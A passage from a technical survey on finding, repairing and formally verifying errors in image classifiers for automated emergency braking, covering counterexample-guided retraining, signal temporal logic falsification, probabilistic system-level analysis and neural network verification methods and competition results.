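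Using the features that failures share to choose training pictures can reduce the number needed. Dreossi and colleagues found that three car models with uncommon designs and three cluttered backgrounds occurred most often among the counterexamples. When they used such patterns to restrict the search, they found 329 errors in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 by random sampling. Adding 250 pictures from the restricted search to the training data gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1%, almost the same as adding 750 random counterexamples. The later VerifAI toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues includes this method and can also select the counterexamples that most resemble each other.

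The study then repeated the cycle of searching and retraining three times. The next table shows the precision of the best detector from each round on the original test set and on the counterexamples from each search.

| Detector | Original test set | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | | |
| After round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | |
| After round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
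| After round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Every search found new errors in a detector that scored about 99% on the original test set. Each search kept only pictures on which the current detector failed, so the low figures of 59.2% and 53.1% don't mean that the detector got worse. The decline from 86.5% to 83.8% on the first set is more worrying, because it suggests that the third round partly undid an earlier repair. Another third-round detector, trained with a larger share of counterexamples, fell to 75.1% on the same pictures, and neither drop appeared in the accuracy on the original test set.

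Errors became rarer overall. The first three searches for counterexamples took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped a fourth after more than 50. If each search checked pictures at the same speed and collected the same number of counterexamples, the error rate fell roughly fourfold between the first search and the third. All training and test pictures came from one generator, so the experiment doesn't show how the repaired detector would perform on real photographs.

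### Retraining with Scenic

Fremont and colleagues tried adding pictures of a general difficult condition to the training data, instead of individual failures. They trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 pictures from a collection recorded in Grand Theft Auto V, then replaced 250 of them with pictures generated with Scenic in which one car partly hides another. Because the total stayed at 5,000, the improvement did not come from having more pictures.

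On partly hidden cars, precision averaged over eight training runs rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and recall from 65.7% to 67.3%. If the spreads that Fremont and colleagues report are standard deviations, the precision gain is about 2.5 times its standard error, but the recall gain is only about one standard error and could be chance. On the original test images, precision and recall stayed within 0.2 percentage points of their old values, so the repair did not noticeably worsen detection there.

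Another experiment began with a picture of one car that the detector reported as three. Fremont and colleagues generated 150 variations from each of several Scenic programs, keeping some features fixed and changing others. Precision was 80.3% when they changed the car's model and colour but only 50.5% when they changed the background, so the background was not the main cause of the error. Further variations pointed to the car's closeness to the camera and the angle of view.

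They then replaced 10% of a 4,000-picture training set and retrained the detector. The table gives results on general road scenes.

| Replacement pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Crops, flips and blurs of the failed picture | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training the detector on images that fit the broadest description of the failure helped most, while training on copies of the failed image made it worse. The most helpful training reduced false boxes but raised the share of missed cars from 7.3% to 8.4%. This increase may be due to chance. If it is real, the reduction in false boxes is not worth it for an emergency braking system, where a missed car can cause a collision.

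*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) applied a related repair to real driving images by balancing the conditions in the training set and adding generated images. The retrained YOLOv5 detector outperformed baseline models, but an overall score does not show whether it has acquired new blind spots.

### Checking whether the errors have moved

Testers can measure how retraining changes the errors by running the old and new networks on the same settings and counting the errors corrected and the errors introduced. Suppose the old network fails at 500 of 10,000 settings and the new one at 300. If retraining corrected 420 errors and introduced 220, the error rate has fallen from 5% to 3%, but 220 of the 300 remaining errors are at settings the old network classified correctly. If 150 of those new errors involve cars 40 to 45 metres away at dusk, retraining has created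 a new error region.

Any retraining moves some errors, so testers need control copies retrained for the same number of steps without the counterexamples. If the control copies also show about 220 new errors, the counterexamples did not cause them, although the developers still have to deal with the new region.

The retrained network may fail at settings between those already tested, so the search has to start again. It needs at least as many pictures as before, with samples chosen based on the retrained network's outputs. Counterexamples from earlier rounds stay in the test set so that a later repair can't undo an earlier one unnoticed.

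The test pictures should also include cars and backgrounds that are not in the retraining set, much as Pei and colleagues tested their retrained VGG-16 on different photographs. For a road classifier, some should be real photographs of the condition that retraining was meant to fix, such as parked cars at dusk, because a network can also learn the outline that an image generator leaves around a pasted car.

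## Tracing classifier errors to collisions

An error map shows where a classifier fails, but not whether the vehicle then crashes. The braking system may rely on another sensor at the distance where the classifier fails, or the classifier may recognise the car ahead a few frames later, still in time to brake. To find out, a tester needs a requirement for the whole vehicle and a way to run the vehicle with the classifier's errors included.

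### The specification problem

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argued in 2016 that nobody can write a formal definition of "car" in terms of pixels. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page from the University of York, agree that the specifications of perception systems are unbounded and don't translate into provable constraints. They also doubt the usual substitute, local robustness, because the distance δ around each image is arbitrary and nobody can list in advance all the images a vehicle will encounter.

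Dreossi and colleagues respond by specifying the vehicle's behaviour instead. They require that the vehicle never hit the obstacle, which can be defined in terms of distance without referring to pixels. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) makes the same argument, using a safe distance of 5 metres from obstacles as its example. On a real road, someone must still decide what counts as an obstacle, for example whether a plastic bag does.

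### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are comparisons such as dist(t) > 0, where dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle at time t. Users combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The collision requirement is

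G(¬(dist(t) ≤ 0))

The operators can also have time limits. For example, G(dist(t) < 30 → F[0, 0.5] (brake(t) > 0)) requires the car to brake within half a second whenever the obstacle is closer than 30 metres.

A run of the vehicle either meets such a formula or breaks it. STL robustness, written ρ, also measures by how much:

ρ(dist > 0, t) = dist(t)

ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)

ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))

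ρ(G φ, t) = min over t′ ≥ t of ρ(φ, t′)

ρ(F φ, t) = max over t′ ≥ t of ρ(φ, t′)

For the collision requirement, robustness is simply the smallest distance during the run. If the vehicle stops 9 metres short of the obstacle, the robustness is 9. (The definition printed by Dreossi and colleagues has the opposite sign, but their results follow the convention used here.)

A search program can try to push this number below zero. Runs that stop 12, 7 and 3 metres short are all safe, but the program can use the shrinking distances to work out where a collision is likely. The Berkeley study used Breach, a falsification tool that works this way.

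### Compositional falsification

Searching for collisions directly would mean varying the vehicle's speed, its distance and every possible picture at once. Dreossi and colleagues split the problem in two, which they call compositional falsification:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right. Simulate braking from many starting speeds and distances, and record the set of safe starts, U⁺.
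2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong and record the safe starts again, as U⁻.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result, U⁺ \ U⁻, is the region of uncertainty.
4. Convert the distances in that region into image parameters, and search only the matching pictures for misclassifications.
5. Rerun the full system, with the real classifier, on the misclassified pictures.

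The two simplified simulations don't use images, so they take little compute. They also show the starting conditions whose outcome the classifier can't affect. A start outside U⁺ leads to a collision even with perfect perception, and the remedy is better brakes or a lower speed. A start in U⁻ is safe even if the classifier never detects the car. If a misclassification in the region of uncertainty is harmless, testers update the region and repeat the search until they find a collision or run out of time.

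### The Simulink braking study

The Berkeley group applied the method to a vehicle modelled in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. The vehicle starts 0 to 60 metres from a stationary car and approaches it at an initial speed of 0 to 40 mph. Radar measures the distance exactly when the car is within 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system depends on a camera and an image classifier, and enters a warning mode when the classifier detects a car. The system can then move to automatic braking and, if a crash is unavoidable, to full braking.

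Only starts beyond 30 metres can therefore be in the region of uncertainty. The study's second image parameter is the distance divided by 200 metres, and these starts have values from 0.15 to 0.30. The picture search can ignore the other 85% of the distance axis.

One candidate in the region had an initial speed of 25 mph and an initial distance of 40 metres. AlexNet tends to miss cars in the centre of the road in dark pictures, so Dreossi and colleagues chose a picture with the car in the centre and a brightness of 0.2. The full simulation ended in a collision, with a robustness of −24.60. They found two more collisions the same way, then moved the car sideways in those two pictures to positions where their map of AlexNet's answers showed no error.

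| Starting speed | Starting distance | Lateral position of the car | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | 0.5 (centre) | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 0.5 (centre) | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 1.0 (far right) | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.5 (centre) | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.0 (far left) | 12.41 |

The paired runs are the best evidence in the study. Speed, distance and brightness stay the same within each pair, so the change from collision to safe stop must come from the classifier's output.

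Other misclassifications in the region were harmless. Starts at 24 mph and 35 metres, 25 mph and 45 metres, and 28 mph and 50 metres gave robustness values of 7.40, 7.67 and 9.93. Time to impact at constant speed would not have predicted which starts were harmless. It was 3.3 seconds for the harmless start at 24 mph and 4.0 seconds for the start at 31 mph that ended in a collision.

Inception-v3's isolated error was harmless for a different reason. The car in that picture is 4.88 metres away, where the braking system uses radar instead of the camera. From that distance, the simulated vehicle collides at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph even with a perfect classifier, so correcting the error would not prevent any collisions. In a vehicle without radar, the same error could matter a great deal.

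The speeds and distances are specific to this model and don't carry over to real cars. A car that brakes at 8 m/s², typical of hard braking on dry asphalt, stops from 25 mph in about 8 metres and from 4 mph in about 20 centimetres. With exact radar within 30 metres, it would avoid all three collisions in the table without a camera. The simulated vehicle must therefore brake late or weakly, or keep accelerating first. If the robustness values are in metres, the vehicle ended up about 24 metres beyond the obstacle's position, which supports this explanation.

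The study also reports only one picture for each run, although the view changes as the vehicle approaches. At 25 mph, the vehicle takes 0.9 seconds, or 27 frames at 30 frames per second, to cover the 10 metres between the start and the radar's range. AlexNet might recognise the car in some of those frames. The cow-detection study avoided this problem by sending the simulator's camera images to the network throughout the run.

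### What would turn the search into a proof

Finding no collision in the region of uncertainty does not prove that none exists, because the search only samples the region. Dreossi and colleagues say the method still lacks a verifier that can prove safety for the two simplified systems and a systematic way to cover the whole region.

For the simplified systems, the verifier would have to compute every state the vehicle can reach from a range of starting speeds and distances, under every sequence of right and wrong classifications. Testing a classifier that is always wrong is enough only if a mix of right and wrong classifications is never more dangerous. This is plausible for a simple brake, where each detection can only make the vehicle slow down sooner, but it could be false for a controller that releases the brake and restarts a timer whenever a detection disappears.

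The verifier would divide the starting conditions inside the region of uncertainty into small cells. For each cell, it would try to prove that the classifier is right on every matching picture, or that the vehicle stops in time despite the errors. If it could prove neither, it would split the cell and try again. The proof would be complete once no undecided cells remained. It would still depend on the assumption that the radar is exact, on the model of the brakes, and on how well the generated pictures match what a camera records.

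### From error rates to the probability of meeting a requirement

Developers often know their detector's error rate but not which inputs cause the errors. Badithela and colleagues showed how to convert such rates into the probability that a vehicle meets its requirement. They start from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the network outputs each possible label for each true label.

In the example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells, with a crossing beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop there otherwise. At each step, the perception system outputs a label, and the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. The car brakes towards a stop for "pedestrian", slows to one cell per step for "other object" and speeds up for "empty".

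In the example matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian as "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "other object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. These probabilities, together with the car's position and speed, form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the requirement, which is written in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that uses discrete steps.

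One case is simple enough to check by hand. A car that starts at a speed of 10 needs all ten of its steps to stop in time. The first nine labels must be "pedestrian" or "other object", since both slow the car, and the last must be "pedestrian":

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

The network labels the pedestrian correctly two thirds of the time, but the car stops correctly in only 9% of runs. (The paper prints 0.895, a misplaced decimal point.) A wrong label can still help in this example, because the car also slows when the network mistakes the pedestrian for another object.

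Raising recall for pedestrians makes a correct stop more likely, but it usually causes more stops when no pedestrian is present, which the specification also forbids. The detector with the highest recall therefore does not always best satisfy the whole specification.

A single confusion matrix counts a pedestrian missed at 90 metres the same as one missed at 5. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) therefore made a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. They ran YOLOv3 on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and it detected only 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 metres.

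They also counted pedestrians by group, because a car has to stop whether the detector finds one member of a group or all of them. Of the 81 frames with pedestrians but no other objects within 10 metres, YOLOv3 correctly reported pedestrians in 22 (27%), whereas it detected 20% of individual pedestrians. Grouping and splitting by distance both raised the calculated probability of meeting the requirement, and splitting by distance roughly doubled it at low speeds. Even so, the probability was only about 20% at a maximum speed of 1. The detector had not been trained on nuScenes, used one camera and had no tracking. With randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 100% once the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

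*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the best choice of detector also depends significantly on the planner and controller.

### Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates

A model built from a confusion matrix can make an unsafe vehicle appear safe. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons: the measured rates come from a limited number of pictures, and the true rate changes within each distance range.

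Their method replaces each rate with a confidence interval. If there are ten distance ranges and the tester wants 95% confidence overall, each range gets a 99.5% interval, so that the ten chances of error add up to at most 5%. If the detector found the obstacle in all 100 pictures from one range, the interval for that range runs from 94.2% to 100%.

The method then widens each interval to allow for changes in detection probability within the distance range. In a synthetic test by Cleaveland and colleagues, this probability falls smoothly from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40, so an average of about 50% would be too optimistic for the far end. They estimate the change by fitting a smooth curve to all the data, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of a safe stop that the intervals allow.

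In the synthetic test, the resulting range contained the observed share of safe runs for every width of distance range they tried. Without the widening step, it did so only when the distance ranges were very narrow. They also applied the method to emergency braking with the detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, and report that the method's estimates were conservative there too, unlike those of simpler methods.

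The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection probability changes within each range. This assumption is doubtful when a classifier has small error regions. If a detector misses every car between 42 and 44 metres, a smooth curve will not show the gap, and the calculated lower limit may be too high.

### Closed-loop results with current detectors

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle reacts to the detector's output, and each reaction changes the next image. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) ran such tests in CARLA on a vehicle that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios.

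The vehicle completed all 54 scenarios safely when it used exact positions from the simulator. When YOLOv8n detected the car ahead and another network detected the lane, 45 scenarios were unsafe, and only the nine in clear weather were safe. Perception errors therefore caused the failures, as in the Berkeley comparison with a perfect classifier. But the five other weather settings were deliberately extreme, and "unsafe" includes leaving the lane, so 45 out of 54 is not a collision rate for ordinary driving.

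Miao and colleagues then added a correction based on a perception contract, which specifies the range of outputs that the perception system may produce in each true state of the vehicle. Their program estimates which true states could have produced a given output and passes the most dangerous one to the controller. If the detector reports a car 35 metres ahead and the true distance could be from 26 to 38 metres, the controller acts as if the car were 26 metres ahead.

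The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8%. Its proof of safety applies only if the true state is always among the estimated ones. The program learned its estimates from data, and they contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to estimates that missed the true state. The results also depended heavily on the steering controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, and 12 and 6 with the other two.

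Other recent methods also bound perception errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives statistical bounds from data and lets them vary with the vehicle's state, since errors often depend more on the state than on elapsed time. A verifier can then use these bounds instead of the pixels. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses a model of perception errors to derive an upper bound on the vehicle's long-run driving error and conditions under which the vehicle stays stable.

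When closed-loop tests require too many resources, testers can weigh errors in recorded drives by their likely consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weighs each error by the braking it would require. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second needs to brake at 5.6 m/s² to stop for a car 20 metres ahead, but at only 1.1 m/s² for one 100 metres ahead, so missing the nearer car is the more serious error. Training can also emphasise dangerous errors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that this reduced the collision rate of driving systems trained as a single unit.

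### Errors over several frames

The Markov chain models draw a new label at every step, as if errors in successive frames were independent. Real vehicles have a tracker, software that remembers objects from earlier frames. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a vehicle doesn't need to detect an object in every image to track it, so a model without a tracker can overstate the danger of scattered errors. Badithela and colleagues leave tracking to future work. But treating errors as independent can greatly understate the danger of an error region.

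*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses 20% of cars in each frame. If misses are independent between frames, the chance of missing the car in all 14 frames of a given series is 0.2¹⁴, or about 1 in 6 billion. If the detector instead misses one car in five throughout the approach, perhaps because of the car's colour, the error rate per frame is still 20%, but one approach in five ends in a crash.

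The length of an error region therefore matters as much as its existence. At 25 metres per second and 30 frames per second, nine frames cover 7.5 metres, so the tracker could bridge a five-metre error region but not a 12-metre one. The tracker helps only if the detector has already found the car.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) bases its safety argument on patterns of errors over several frames that can cause a crash in a given driving situation. In a left turn across traffic, for example, the dangerous pattern is missing or misplacing an oncoming vehicle for long enough that the turn begins. Developers estimate how often the situation arises, how often the pattern occurs in it and how often a crash follows. If the situation arises once every 1,000 kilometres, the pattern occurs in one of every 10,000 such situations, and a crash always follows, the estimate is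 one crash per 10 million kilometres. The estimate leaves out crashes caused by patterns that the developers did not list.

### Combining the camera with other sensors

The Simulink vehicle switches from camera to radar at 30 metres, so it is easy to tell which sensor is responsible. Dreossi and colleagues point out that real vehicles combine cameras, radar and laser scanners, often with other learned components, and that their method would need to scale up substantially to handle them. In such vehicles, a camera error matters only if the other sensors fail to make up for it. If camera and radar each miss 1% of obstacles, both miss the same one in 0.01% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 1% of cases when they fail on the same obstacles. Multiplying separately measured error rates can therefore underestimate how often both sensors miss an obstacle.

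*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a system in which radar locates a possible obstacle and the camera checks a small crop of the image. The system braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat. With so few sessions, the true rate of missed braking could be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. It also braked in all three staged sessions without a threat, which is consistent with a setting chosen to avoid missed obstacles. It braked in 29 of 33 sessions of ordinary driving, and a manual review found a real obstacle in the vehicle's path each time. The camera can reject a false radar target, but it never checks for obstacles that the radar misses.

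## Proving correct classification under small pixel changes

A proof that a classifier makes no errors in the region of uncertainty must cover every image in that region. Most research on proofs for classifiers covers a simpler set, the images made by slightly changing the pixels of a single image.

### The local robustness query

Let x₀ be a picture with the correct label c, and let f_j(x) be the network's score for label j on picture x. The verifier has to show that

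f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every label j ≠ c and every picture x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, so the pictures within ε of x₀ form a box around it. The query covers both local robustness, with ε in place of the earlier δ, and correct classification of x₀. A proof therefore shows that the network classifies every picture in the box correctly.

Researchers usually rescale colour values from 0–255 to 0–1. At ε = 1/255, every value can rise or fall by one step, a change too small for a person to notice. The verifier also covers values between the steps, so it may report a counterexample that no ordinary camera could record.

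The standard query is too strict for a braking system whose network uses ImageNet's labels. If a one-step pixel change turns "minivan" into "beach wagon", the query counts this as an error, although the system should brake for both. A better query requires that, for every near-copy, some car label scores higher than all the labels that don't mean "car". VNN-LIB, the usual file format for such properties, can express this because it lets users combine conditions with "and" and "or".

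### Interval bounds, linear relaxation, and branch and bound

The box contains too many images to check one at a time, so the verifier calculates a lower bound on f_c − f_j that holds for all of them. If this bound is positive for every other class j, the proof is complete. A negative bound is inconclusive, because there may be a counterexample or the bound may be too loose.

A network with one pixel and two neurons is enough to show the main methods. Let x be the change to the pixel, from −1 to 1, and let m be the score for "car" minus the score for "no car":

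m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.6

The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0, so the answer is always "car". The verifier has to prove this without trying every x.

**Interval bounds** track the smallest and largest possible value of every number in the network. As x runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) runs from 0 to 1. The second neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so its output runs from 0 to 1.5. Combining the smallest first output with the largest second output gives

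2·0 − 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9

No value of x produces this combination, because the first output is 0 only if x is at most 0, and the second is 1.5 only if x is 1. The method does not account for both neurons depending on the same pixel.

Interval bounds are quick to compute but can become very wide in a deep network. If every input to a weighted sum can change by up to ε, the result can change by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a kernel with 27 weights of size 0.1, that sum is 2.7. Sixteen such layers could widen an interval by a factor of about 8 million, unless the ReLUs cut off part of it.

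**Linear relaxation** keeps x in the formula. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The first neuron raises m, so the lower bound on m uses its lower line, αx. The second neuron reduces m, so the bound uses its upper line, which is 0.75(x + 1). Together they give

m(x) ≥ 2αx − 0.75(x + 1) + 0.6 = (2α − 0.75)x − 0.15

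With α = 0.375, x cancels out and the bound is −0.15. With α = 0, the bound is −0.9, the same as with intervals, and with α = 1 it is −1.4, which is worse. Good verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of all neurons to raise the final bound.

**Branch and bound** divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here a split at x = 0 is enough. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0. The second neuron's input now runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5(x + 1), and

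m(x) ≥ −0.5(x + 1) + 0.6 = 0.1 − 0.5x ≥ 0.1

For x from 0 to 1, neither neuron's input is negative, so both ReLUs simply pass it on:

m(x) = 2x − (x + 0.5) + 0.6 = x + 0.1 ≥ 0.1

Both bounds are positive, which proves the answer is "car" for every x from −1 to 1. The bound of 0.1 is also exact. Interval bounds could also prove this by splitting, but they still give −0.9 for the right half, and the verifier would have to cut that half into at least four pieces.

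An image has too many colour values to split the range of each one, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead. One case assumes that a neuron's input is at least zero, and the other that it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in both cases. Thirty undecided neurons allow more than a billion combinations, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most cases early. A positive bound for one case also settles all its subcases.

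Given enough time, this process finds a proof or a counterexample for any ReLU network, so it is complete, unlike linear relaxation alone. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) notes that complete methods usually require more computation and scale less well.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for 13 tools. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 points for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers run the tools on rented computers of equal cost.

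α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won. The α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a technique that builds the case splits into the bounds. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, which also covers aircraft controllers, power grids and a scaled-down YOLO detector. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Both verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

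The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five groups of image classifiers. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 32 × 32 pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Networks | Parameters | Permitted change | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | One to all 150,528 colour values, by an unstated amount | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
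| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | ε = 1/255 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | ε = 1/255 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Three binarized networks, German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | ε = 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, on an unstated scale | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | ε = 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 is the network most relevant to those in the Berkeley studies because, like AlexNet and Inception-v3, it is a full-size classifier trained on ImageNet. The tools Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 16, 15 and 15 of its 18 properties, respectively, so proofs are possible for networks of this size. But there were only 18 properties, some allowed only a single pixel to change, and nobody can judge how strong the guarantees are without knowing how much the pixels were allowed to change.

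Neurons whose inputs can cross zero within the box make a proof hard, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to its difficulty. If a neuron's input stays on one side of zero throughout the box, its ReLU is linear there and the verifier needs no relaxation for it. A small enough pixel change leaves most neurons in this state, even in a network with 138 million parameters.

The traffic-sign networks come closest to a driving task. Their makers chose three images for each network and tested each image at five values of ε. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one. No tool proved any property, but at most nine of the 45 properties were true, so this result doesn't show that proofs for such networks always fail.

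If the ε values refer to the 0–255 scale, a change of 15 steps adds visible grain but leaves a sign readable, and the counterexamples reveal real weaknesses. Some of them, however, may be pictures that the networks misclassified before any change. The benchmark's description mentions no check for this, and such a picture counts as a counterexample at every ε if the property uses the true label. The networks' accuracies on German signs are 96.5%, 95.3% and 81.5%, so one would expect about one such picture among the nine.

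### Why solve rates don't rank architectures

The share of proved instances depends heavily on which pictures the benchmark includes. For the CIFAR-100 networks, it excludes pictures that simple linear bounds could already handle and includes about 18% with known counterexamples, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. The selection for TinyImageNet was similar. The counterexample rates of 17% and 19% in the table therefore mostly reflect how the pictures were selected.

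The selection does make the benchmark a good test of branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits the problem into subproblems. On TinyImageNet, it found 35 counterexamples and proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139, many in 20 to 40 seconds. Hardware may explain part of the gap, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

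The makers of the vision transformer benchmark removed both the easy images and those with known counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, but a benchmark with hardly any counterexamples can't reveal false proofs. α,β-CROWN's count of 123 proofs is therefore safer to rely on.

Even two networks that give the same answer to every picture can have different solve rates. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is simply z. Two neurons can compute the same output:

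z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

The rewriting would not change the network's behaviour on the road, but the inputs of both new neurons cross zero when z passes 2, so the verifier now has to relax them or split on them. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 instances of this benchmark, but PyRAT solved only 94 and SuperSimple 52.

A fairer comparison would use the same randomly chosen pictures for every network and more than one ε. Bosman, Berger and colleagues study the critical ε, the value at which a network stops being robust around a given picture, and plot its distribution over many pictures. Two networks may both be robust at 1/255 on 60% of pictures, while one stays robust up to 4/255 on most of these and the other fails at 2/255. A solve rate at 1/255 alone would not show that difference. Finding the critical ε requires many proofs per picture, and the computation this takes limited the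 precision of their distributions for some CIFAR and traffic-sign networks.

### Layers that make proofs hard

Some layers are harder to bound than a convolution followed by a ReLU. With max pooling, the verifier may not know which number in a block is the largest. If one number runs from 2 to 3 and the others stay below 1, the first always wins and the step is exact. If their ranges overlap, the verifier has to consider several possible winners. One solution is to rewrite the maximum with ReLUs:

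max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

Max pooling over a 2 × 2 block of numbers can be rewritten using three ReLUs. VGG-16's first pooling layer has 802,816 blocks, so rewriting it adds 2.4 million ReLUs. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), this conversion let the tool nnenum analyse VGG-type networks for the first time.

Binarized networks, such as the traffic-sign classifiers, restrict many of their numbers to −1 and +1 to save memory and energy. They use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1 as its input passes zero. If an input can lie anywhere from −0.001 to 0.001, the output of a ReLU varies by at most 0.001, but the output of a sign function can be −1 or +1. Narrowing the input range doesn't reduce this uncertainty until the whole range is on one side of zero, and the next layer may add up thousands of such outputs.

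The jump also makes counterexamples harder to find. Many search methods follow the slope of the network's output, but a sign function is flat everywhere except at the jump. This may be why PyRAT found only one counterexample where α,β-CROWN found 36. Even α,β-CROWN took 316 seconds to find one of its counterexamples, though it found several others in about one second each.

Since a binarized neuron has only two possible outputs, researchers can also state the verification problem as an integer program, an optimisation over whole-number variables. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) tested this approach on nine networks that classify handwritten digits. Each digit image has 784 values, compared with 12,288 for the largest traffic-sign images.

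Attention layers cause a different problem because they multiply numbers that all depend on the picture, and they use exponentials and a division to turn scores into weights. One split makes the linear bounds on a ReLU exact because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but a product of two varying numbers is curved everywhere, so splitting only reduces the error. Interval bounds on products can also be too loose. If a runs from −1 to 1, the interval rule for products puts a·a between −1 and 1, although a square can't be negative.

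The competition's vision transformers are small for this reason, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. Their makers also replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. Even on these networks, which have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 instances undecided after 100 seconds each. The transformers in current driving systems are much larger, so proofs of this kind are still far from covering them.

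### Training for provable robustness

Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier. Adversarial training searches for slightly changed images that the network misclassifies and trains the network on them. This makes counterexamples rarer, but the bounds on the network's scores may remain too loose for a proof. Certified training includes these bounds in the training objective. At each step, the program computes a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on every other label's score across all allowed pixel changes. It then adjusts the weights to push the lower bound above all the upper bounds.

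The two-neuron network shows why certified training can reduce accuracy. Raising its constant from 0.6 to 1.6 would lift the interval bound from −0.9 to 0.1 and make the proof trivial, but it would also bias the network towards "car" on pictures of an empty road. Certified training has to find weights that give narrow intervals and still distinguish cars from empty roads, which rules out many accurate networks.

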